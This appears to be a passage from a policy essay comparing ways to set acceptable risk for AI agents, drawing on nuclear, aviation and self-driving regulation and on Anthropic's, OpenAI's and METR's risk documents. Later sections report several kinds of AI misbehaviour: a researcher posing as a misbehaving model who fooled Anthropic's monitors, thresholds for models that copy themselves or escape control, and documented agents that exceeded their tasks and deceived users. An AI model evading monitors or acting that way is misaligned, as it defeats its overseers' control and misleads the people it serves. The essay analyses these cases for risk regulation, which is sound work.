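Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that for people outside a technical field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. If engineers put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that they are mistaken and the true figure is one in 10,000, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times their estimate. A fixed limit doesn't remove this error, but regulators can leave room for it by setting the limit well below the risk they want to avoid.

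### Numbers that regulators set in advance

Under the proportional rule, if a developer persuades a regulator that its agent is worth $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion, the permitted number of deaths rises from 100 to 1,000, even though the agent is no safer. With a fixed limit, the developer gains nothing by exaggerating the benefit, though it can still dispute the estimate of risk.

Radiation protection combines a test of benefit with fixed limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, requires that any new source of exposure do more good than harm. Operators must then keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Planned activities also may not expose a member of the public to a radiation dose of more than 1 millisievert a year, which is less than half the average from natural background. The limit is the same for a power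 station that supplies a city and a factory that makes smoke alarms. It does not apply to patients, who benefit from their own scans and treatment, and authorities can allow higher doses in emergencies.

The safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986 do not depend on how much electricity a plant produces. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, or about one in two million a year. Chernobyl killed few people immediately, and according to Linnerooth-Bayer, the NRC worried afterwards that this goal alone would allow accidents too often. It added a guideline of no more than one large release of radioactive material per million years of operation. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, also report a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. At those rates, a fleet of 100 reactors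 would on average have one damaged core per century and one large release every 10,000 years.

Aviation's ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours likewise stays the same whether an airliner is full or half-empty. Regulators derived it from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, or one per ten million hours, and divided that rate by 100, the number of possible catastrophic failures they assumed an aircraft had.

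In the industries Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies still commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm when they define acceptable risk. But they set the figure for a whole class of activities, so an individual operator cannot get it changed by citing its own benefits. Medicine is the exception, because regulators judge each drug's risks against its own benefits.

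### Arbitrary figures and lost lives

Critics can fairly call these figures arbitrary. An aircraft doesn't have exactly 100 ways to fail catastrophically. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation specialists, advised against putting a number on the health risks of doses below 50 millisieverts in one year or 100 over a lifetime, above natural background. The yearly figure is 50 times the public limit.

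Hansson calls that position untenable because serious harm can go undetected. Epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if the rate rises by about 10% or more. If a disease normally kills one person in ten, a pollutant could kill an additional one in 100 of the people exposed without the increase showing up clearly. Waiting for proof of harm would leave those people unprotected, so regulators have good reason to choose a cautious limit even if a slightly different one would do as well. A limit that rises with benefits also involves an arbitrary choice, because someone has to decide how much harm a given benefit justifies.

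More seriously, a fixed limit can cause more deaths than it prevents. The prescription checker discussed earlier prevented 200 deaths a year and caused 10, and a limit of five deaths would have blocked it. The problem arises partly because such a limit counts total deaths rather than each person's risk. If the agent served 20 million patients who shared its risk equally, each would face a one-in-two-million chance of death a year, well below the British upper limit for the public. A limit on individual risk would allow this agent but still block one that concentrated the same ten deaths among 1,000 people.

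Even a well-designed limit would block some beneficial agents. Defenders of a fixed limit can accept this if regulators cannot reliably tell which agents are beneficial. Suppose ten developers ask for exceptions, each claiming that its agent would save 190 lives on balance. If nine are right and the tenth agent kills 2,000 people, granting every request causes 290 more deaths than it prevents. But if the tenth agent would kill only 1,000, refusing every request leads to 710 more deaths than granting them all. A fixed limit is easiest to defend where a single mistake could do great harm and the claims of benefit are hard to check.

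### Intolerable-risk thresholds for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advised governments and developers on where to set that point. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and hold that no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. Regulators may weigh benefits against risks below that level.

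A model crosses one of their thresholds for autonomy if it can copy itself or escape its developer's control, carry out open-ended tasks that contribute to critical steps in improving AI models, or substantially speed up research in sensitive fields. They also want a margin of safety. For models that anyone can download, that might mean stopping halfway to the level of a human expert. They think some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's guardrails, because attackers can get around nearly all guardrails.

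The recommendations are much less precise than the limits in aviation. Raman and colleagues define a "substantial" increase in risk as something greater than detectable, and their sample thresholds contain placeholders such as "x%" instead of figures. The thresholds range from chemical weapons to job losses that leave large groups with no means to subsist. Raman and colleagues also say that crossing some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of an immediate halt. A developer could therefore accept every recommendation and still dispute whether its model had crossed a threshold, or what it had to do next.

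Raman and colleagues reply that limits should be "good, not perfect", because reliable estimates might not come until after the harm. They also want someone other than the developer to set them. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt the development or deployment of a model that crossed one.

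Campos and colleagues want regulators to set a numerical risk tolerance. They warn that without a well-defined tolerance, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less adequate. They also observe that developers have few ways to reduce the most serious risks other than limiting what their models can do, so a strict number could stop a more capable model entirely. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms. They would accept a detailed cost-benefit analysis as justification. A developer that expected large enough benefits could use such an analysis to defend a looser limit, so the limit would be fully fixed only if someone other than the developer set it.

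### A limit on autonomy itself

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a limit that can be applied without estimating probabilities. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up, and argue that nobody should build systems at the highest level. At the first level, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses which part of a program runs; at the third, which tools to use and how; and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond the constraints its developers set.

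They examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and found that many of the risks grew with autonomy. Their security argument explains why they draw the line at the top level. Below that level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that can write any code may find a way to do so that developers didn't foresee.

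Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could help with problems like climate change and hunger and produce large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most advanced systems. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and think partly autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Their ban is therefore less absolute than it sounds, because strong evidence of a benefit available only through full autonomy would weaken the case for it. They also find that agents can become more helpful and efficient as autonomy increases.

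The level of autonomy is also an imperfect guide to harm. An agent that writes and runs its own code inside a sealed test environment may be harmless, while one that uses only approved tools could empty a bank account. Coding agents such as Claude Code already write and run new code, so a ban on that ability would cover products in everyday use. Mitchell and colleagues want to ban agents that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", so the main question is whether an agent can get around its controls.

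Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found the error because they could compare independent warning systems. A reviewer who approves an agent's commands out of habit has formal control but may provide little protection. A limit on autonomy would therefore have to specify which actions need approval, what reviewers can see, and how long they have to act.

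## Judging an agent against what it replaces or what rivals release

Regulators who can't put a monetary value on an agent's benefits or agree on a limit on its risk can still compare the agent with what already exists. One version of this rule requires the agent to be at least as safe as the people or system whose work it takes over. The other considers only the risk the agent adds to a world that already contains rivals' models.

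Suppose a company's clerks pay 10 forged invoices a year, a rival's agent would pay 50, and a new agent would pay 30. The new agent fails when compared with the clerks it replaces, because it would pay three times as many forged invoices, but it passes when compared with the rival's agent, because a company that chose it over the rival's would pay fewer.

### Trains and cars

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). A new rail system must carry no more overall risk than an equivalent existing one, so designers can trade one hazard against another. If a driverless metro line would cause two more door injuries a year but prevent five collision injuries, it passes. Each new line can serve as the comparison for the next, so the standard tends to tighten as railways improve. A baseline set by rivals' AI models doesn't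 tend to tighten in this way, because a rival can release a riskier model.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving applied a similar idea to cars in 2017. It held that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human drivers cause, which it called "a positive balance of risks". But it also said that in an unavoidable crash, the people whose journeys create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating it.

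Comparing a self-driving car with human drivers depends on which drivers serve as the baseline, because the average includes drunk, tired and reckless ones. Suppose everyone drives the same distance and a tenth of drivers cause half of all serious crashes. The other nine-tenths then cause serious crashes at 56% of the average rate, so a car 20% safer than average would be 44% more dangerous than they are. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids using this average by requiring safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

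A stricter baseline can lead to more road deaths if it delays cars that are already better than most drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

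Few of those lives would be saved by the first 10% improvement in safety. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 400 lives a year. Most of the gain comes later, because cars that are already in use improve and spread sooner. That gain would shrink if early crashes turned the public against the cars.

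People want driverless cars to be much more than 10% safer than human drivers. Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that driverless cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that people demand this partly because most of them think they drive better than average, so a car that is just safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

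The best self-driving cars now seem to meet even these demands. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver. Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared them with human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death, which would make the cars almost seven times as safe. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, and a 39% reduction would make them only 1.6 times as safe. By September 2025 the company had passed 127 million miles and put the reduction at about 90%.

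Deaths are too rare to compare this way yet. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

### From drivers to agents

A driverless taxi makes roughly the same journey a human driver would have made. An agent usually replaces the worker and also changes the job, most importantly how often it gets done.

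Suppose a clerk checks and sends 10,000 payments a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong. An agent gets only one in 10,000 wrong, so it is ten times safer per payment. But it is so cheap that the company has it send a million small payments a year, and annual errors rise from 10 to 100.

A developer could fairly answer that the extra 990,000 payments are worth having. They may well be, but someone then has to weigh their value against the 90 extra errors, which the comparison was supposed to avoid. Driverless cars could also increase total harm. If they halve the crash rate per mile but cheap rides triple the miles travelled, crashes go up by half. The second aim in the British Act covers this case, because it concerns road safety as a whole. A rule for agents would need a similar condition on total harm, or at least a cap on how far use could grow before somebody repeated the comparison.

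Some agents replace nobody. If a clinic that used to close at night has an agent answer patients' messages during those hours, there is no human error rate to compare it with. Compared with a closed clinic, every mistake the agent makes is added harm. The agent might easily meet the standard set by a night nurse, but that comparison makes sense only if hiring one was a real option.

The comparison should cover whether failures happen together, as well as expected harm. An agent that makes errors as often as the clerks it replaces may still carry more societal risk, because copies of it can fail at the same time.

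### When each developer adds only a little

Comparing a model with rivals' models is reasonable when people can switch between them. If five agents can already find a certain kind of security flaw, a sixth that is no better at finding it gives attackers little they didn't have.

If every developer relies on this argument, though, it can be used to excuse any amount of risk. Suppose ten developers each offer a model that would help a terrorist group build a weapon, and together the models create a 5% yearly chance of an attack. The group needs only one model, so if any single developer withdrew, the group would use another developer's model. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, and all ten models pass even though the 5% risk remains. The effect is milder when the dangers are separate. Ten agents that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster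 create a total risk of 9.6%, of which the tenth adds 0.9 percentage points.

Anthropic tries to deal with this in its February 2026 Risk Report by assessing absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the weapon example, each of the ten developers would have to report 5% instead of zero. But if a developer has better safeguards than its rivals, its absolute figure could understate the industry's real risk, because the calculation assumes the rivals have the same safeguards.

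The marginal figure is also hard to interpret because the baseline partly depends on the developer. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that others train on its models' outputs without permission, use Claude to build their own AI, learn from the company's research, and attract investment by pointing to what it has shown is possible. Suppose a release directly adds half a percentage point of risk and also brings rivals' models forward by three months. If those models carry a 4% yearly risk, their earlier arrival adds a full point, twice the direct effect. The benefits of rivals' models would also arrive earlier, but a developer that counts those benefits must count the added risk too.

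### Anthropic's conditions for relying on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most detailed account by a developer of when such comparisons may count. The latest version listed on 2 December 2026 was 3.4, from July. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

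The company must publish its risk-benefit determinations in its Risk Reports every three to six months. For each threat, staff first assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, then rate the overall risk. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk and no rate at which benefits offset it.

Two further requirements apply when the argument depends on rivals. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by its small marginal contribution, it must add four things to the report:

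- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how much that comparison affected the risk assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its existing models or building stronger ones
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

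These checks are useful because the argument is easy to abuse, but they depend on the company itself finding that absolute risk is high or that the comparison with rivals mattered a great deal. Executives who rate the risk as low need no extra approval, so an overly optimistic rating both makes the risk look acceptable and removes the scrutiny that might have corrected it. The policy does require the company to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. The Trust can also ask for an outside review at any time, though thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

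Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on how its competitors behave. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
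| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the situation that worries people most, a careless rival close behind. If there is even one such rival, the first two promises no longer apply, even if every other developer is careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it does not commit to doing so. The evidence requirements also matter, because outsiders seldom know how close a competitor is to a new model, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

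Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model in the sense the first promise requires. That promise also covers models it "will imminently develop", so the answer may depend on how far ahead Anthropic believes it is.

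### The benefits in Anthropic's determinations

Anthropic has now made two of the risk-benefit determinations its policy requires. In its February report, it counts only benefits that it adds beyond those of the AI industry as a whole and that it can provide by staying among the leading developers, and it groups them under three headings.

First, it can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses. Its examples include nonprofit discounts of 70–75% and tools that connect Claude to the scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists had used these tools in the previous 28 days.

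Second, it can make safety practices, such as training models to behave well and protecting them from theft, cheap and practical enough for others to copy. It argues that a company has to operate at the frontier to learn what these practices cost.

Third, it can tell governments and the public what its models can do. It cites its publications on dangerous capabilities, its data on AI's effects on jobs, and its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law.

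Anthropic weighs the risks against the benefits in two sentences. It says it currently believes the risks are low for each of its priority threats, though it cannot easily analyse how much it speeds up AI development elsewhere. "With this in mind", it believes its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It doesn't quantify any benefit or say how much risk the benefits could outweigh, but it says this part of the report may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise.

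By August the ratings had risen. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives the new ones.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that sabotage or act against their overseers in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
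| Novel kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic again concluded that its models passed the cost-benefit test, while acknowledging that the answer could change as they become more capable. The benefits it cited this time, as listed by thezvi, include delaying and restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, refusing to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting state safety laws, researching models' character and welfare, and publishing information like the report itself. In his summary, Anthropic argues that it sets a good example and that this should offset its role in advancing the frontier. He sees some merit in several of the claims but points out that the company cannot be objective about whether its own work is worth the risk.

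None of the benefits on his list has a figure attached. Anthropic did give a range for the chance of a catastrophe much worse than Covid caused by a novel weapon, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. thezvi thinks even the high figure may be too low, and adds that a 1 in 50 chance would already make the danger extremely important. Either way, an outsider can't check whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because the risk range spans a factor of 400 and the benefits aren't quantified. The determination is a judgment about whether low risks are worth running, and it would give little guidance if the risks were moderate.

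It also applies to the company as a whole, not to any particular model. Suppose staying at the frontier is worth $10 billion a year to the world, and Anthropic would stay there whether or not it released one particular agent. The $10 billion is then no reason to release that agent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic was making heavy internal use of an unreleased model that outperformed its predecessors on many tasks, and the company had no plans to offer it to customers. If Anthropic could keep some of the benefits of being a leading developer while holding that model back, those benefits would not have justified releasing it.

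Anthropic describes most of the benefits from using its models in a separate document, its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). It reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a full day, and that security workers directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. These are closer to the benefits that matter in the welfare argument, and some can be traced to specific uses. To work out the gain from a given release, an analyst would still have to subtract what the same people could have done with a rival's model. If another company's agent could have found 30,000 of the 33,000 flaws, the benefit to compare with Anthropic's marginal risk is the other 3,000.

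The determination depends entirely on the low ratings, which are open to dispute. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument about automated research and said afterwards that it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

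This is a marginal test with a lower bound on safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all attacks and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could move some way down towards the rival's level but not reach it. The bound depends on the safeguards of the least careful competitor, and the requirement not to add meaningful risk can fail, as described above, when many developers each add very little. However, OpenAI uses an older baseline to decide which capabilities are dangerous. It counts harms that people couldn't cause with tools from around 2021, so a rival's recent model doesn't change whether a capability counts as dangerous.

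Google DeepMind takes a more general position in its Frontier Safety Framework (2025). It says that certain safeguards do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It recommends these safeguards to the industry as a whole and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. For example, if three developers have equally dangerous models and only one protects its model from theft by foreign intelligence services, those services will steal from the other two. But this reasoning doesn't apply to every safeguard. A monitor that stops a company's own agent from deleting customers' databases prevents that harm whether or not any rival has one.

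All three companies reserve the right to do less about safety if others do less. Anthropic requires a written account of the benefits and names who must approve it. OpenAI requires itself to stay safer than the careless rival. A developer could adopt both conditions, and each would cover a weakness in the other. Board approval doesn't limit how far safeguards can fall, and being safer than the worst competitor doesn't show that the remaining risk is worth taking.

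### Whether restraint leaves less careful firms in front

All of these provisions rest on the claim that if a careful firm paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Anthropic puts it, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Whether restraint backfires depends on how many users would switch and how much worse the alternative is. Suppose a careful firm's agent causes $10 of expected harm per customer each year, and a careless rival's causes $30. If the careful firm withdraws its agent, harm falls as long as fewer than a third of its customers move to the rival. With a million customers, the expected annual harm would fall from $10 million to $7.5 million if a quarter switched, but rise to $15 million if half did. If the rival's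 agent is no worse, withdrawing can't increase the harm. A developer that argues restraint would backfire ought to give its estimates of both numbers. Both can be studied. For instance, companies can see where customers go during outages.

Influence on other firms is harder to estimate. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful leading company gets its rivals to adopt better practices. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do so. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that the influence is strongest for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but he is judging his own company, and he doesn't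 say how large the good influence is compared with the acceleration.

Rivals can use the same reasoning. If each of three developers sincerely believes that the other two are less careful, all three will conclude that they must keep going, though at most one of them can be right about being the most careful. One person quoted by Axios in August turned the argument against Anthropic, predicting that if others slowed down and Anthropic didn't commit to an internal pause, it would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do).

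Events in 2026 suggest that firms can hold back more than the argument implies. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also paused its training runs for two weeks after a serious failure, and thezvi notes that the country did not lose to China as a result. Two weeks is too short to show much, though, since a lead of several months would survive it. In November, Anthropic paused general releases, as Eadicicco reported, which tests the argument more directly because the pause reduces Anthropic's sales. The company can still train models and study their safety internally, so it loses far less influence than it would by leaving the frontier. The fear of being overtaken is therefore a much better reason to keep doing research than to put a risky agent on general sale.

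It is also a reason to want rules that bind everyone. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments were adequate. If a regulator held every developer in a market to the same standard, customers could not leave a careful firm for a less careful one, and the firm could no longer cite its rivals to justify taking more risk. The rule would not cover developers abroad. Amodei therefore wants American law to limit the pace of AI development and the United States to seek coordination with China, though he considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

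## One agent judged by each rule, and whether the inputs can be measured

A regulator who wanted to hold every developer to one standard would still have to choose the standard and find the numbers to apply it. Both steps matter a great deal, as an example shows. Suppose an agent renews repeat prescriptions for a million patients a year, one renewal each. It checks each request against the patient's records, then either issues the prescription or passes the request to a doctor.

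- Each patient gains $80 a year in time and trouble saved, so the agent is worth $80 million a year.
- Its ordinary errors, such as missing a dangerous combination of drugs, kill four patients a year, one at a time.
- All its copies use the same drug database. Each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a fault in it kills 1,000 patients, which adds 0.1 expected deaths.
- Doctors and pharmacists doing the same work without the agent would cause ten deaths a year.

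The agent therefore causes 4.1 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per statistical death, that is $41 million of harm.

### What each rule allows

Under the net-benefit test, a benefit of $80 million justifies up to eight deaths a year, so the agent passes with $39 million to spare. If the benefit per patient doubles to $160, the limit doubles to 16 deaths a year.

Starr's cubic rule would multiply the permitted risk by eight when the benefit doubles. The rule needs a starting limit. If that is the eight deaths allowed under the net-benefit test, the new limit is 64 deaths. An agent at that limit would cause $640 million of harm and deliver $160 million of benefit.

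Each patient's risk of death is 4.1 in a million a year. This falls between the British limits for the public, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, so the risk is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose a pharmacist's check of the riskiest renewals would cost $20 million a year and save one life. The check fails a plain cost-benefit test because it costs twice the $10 million value of the life. With a disproportion factor of three, the developer must spend up to $30 million to save that life, so it must pay for the check. With a factor of two, the maximum is $20 million, exactly what the check costs, so the case is borderline.

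The check lowers expected deaths to 3.1 and the net benefit from $39 million to $29 million. ALARP can thus require a developer to pay for a safety measure that cost-benefit analysis would count as a net loss.

The database fault accounts for only a fortieth of the expected deaths, but it is the agent's main problem under a limit on societal risk. It meets HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people, but it would kill 1,000. If the limit fell in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, which is an assumption and not HSE's policy, it would be 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, and the fault would be ten times too likely. If the limit fell with the square of the number of deaths, as the Dutch limit does, the fault would be 200 times too likely.

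ALARP alone might not fix this. Making the fault ten times rarer would prevent 0.09 deaths a year, a benefit worth $900,000. If ALARP required the developer to spend up to three times the benefit, the developer could refuse any remedy that cost more than $2.7 million. If a second, independent database cost $5 million, only the societal limit would require it.

Using the agent results in 5.9 fewer deaths a year than human practice, so it passes this comparison easily unless the comparison also covers the chance of killing 1,000 people at once.

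Finally, a fixed limit of 1 in a million per patient would exclude the agent, whose risk is about 4 in a million. Human practice, at 10 in a million, exceeds the limit by even more. If a regulator applied the limit only to agents, patients would be left with the more dangerous human practice, and about six more of them would die each year than with the agent. The agent would pass under the British upper limit of 1 in 10,000, so people who support fixed limits can still disagree about whether to allow it.

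### Which of its deaths anyone could count

The example gives the error rates, but a real regulator would have to estimate them. Even if the regulator traced every death in a full year of use to its cause, the count would still depend partly on chance. Four deaths in a year are consistent with a true average of about one to ten (a 95% confidence interval), so the regulator could not quite rule out that the agent was as dangerous as the people it replaced. Twenty deaths in five years would narrow the range to between 2.4 and 6.2 a year, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

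Counting errors is faster than counting deaths. Suppose one serious prescribing error in 500 is fatal. Four deaths a year would then imply 2,000 serious errors. If pharmacists reviewed 100,000 of the million renewals, they would find about 200 serious errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 14%. The weak point is the one-in-500 figure used to convert errors into deaths, which might be different for an agent's mistakes than for a doctor's.

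Neither method works for the database fault. To show with 95% confidence that its yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would need about 30,000 years without a fault. Engineers would instead have to estimate the chance from contributing factors, such as how often database updates contain errors and how often existing checks miss them. That is feasible for one database with a known purpose. The worst risks from general-purpose agents are also rare, but their causes are much less well understood.

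### What METR could say about agents inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one of the most thorough outside assessments of those risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

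That conclusion can help a company decide what to monitor, but it can't serve directly as an input to any of the rules above because it gives no yearly probability or number of deaths. "Plausibly" could mean a chance of 2% or 40%.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors. The exercise identifies monitoring a model's reasoning as the most important safeguard, but one person's attempt cannot show how often an attack would succeed.

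METR also lists real incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). In 25 of them, an agent both knowingly exceeded its task and acted deceptively. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs. Calculating a rate would require dividing these counts by the number of tasks in which an incident could have happened and been noticed. Twenty-five cases in a million tasks would mean a thousand times the risk of 25 in a billion. But the incidents come from public documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests, so they have no common denominator.

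METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges limits on its independence. Any of the companies could have left the project without an announcement, and all of them could redact private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships.

### Sixteen answers and a 50% option

Anthropic's February judgment that the risk from automated research was very low has a much narrower basis. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest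 available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

If 16 pharmacists were asked whether the renewal agent would kill more than eight patients next year, and the lowest answer available was "under 50%", all 16 could choose it while believing the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of Anthropic's 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It still objected that Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, since an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation. In its original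 review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

Even if a better survey had produced a confident "no", that would not have shown that the risk was low. METR pointed out that agents could speed up AI research dramatically without fully replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

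METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The lack of reports is good evidence about capability, because somebody would probably have noticed, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. An agent with a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would still go three months without one about 97% of the time.

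### Ratings in words

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It later rated the risk from a newer model as very low but higher than for earlier models. A reader can tell from these ratings that the newer model is riskier, but not whether it is 10% riskier or ten times riskier.

By August the rating for misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) had risen to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the company's detailed argument supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating as a precaution because it had become less certain. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the change reflects greater danger and how much reflects less confidence in the estimate.

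In its August argument, Anthropic treats risk as expected harm, which is the probability that a type of misalignment occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition, but thinks it is useful only to somebody who can measure its three terms. Anthropic mostly describes them in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". If each term could vary tenfold, their product could vary a thousandfold.

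A wide numerical range, such as the one Anthropic gave for catastrophes from novel weapons, shows how uncertain the estimate is and still lets outsiders compare it with a limit. It therefore avoids the false precision that defenders of verbal ratings could object to in a single number.

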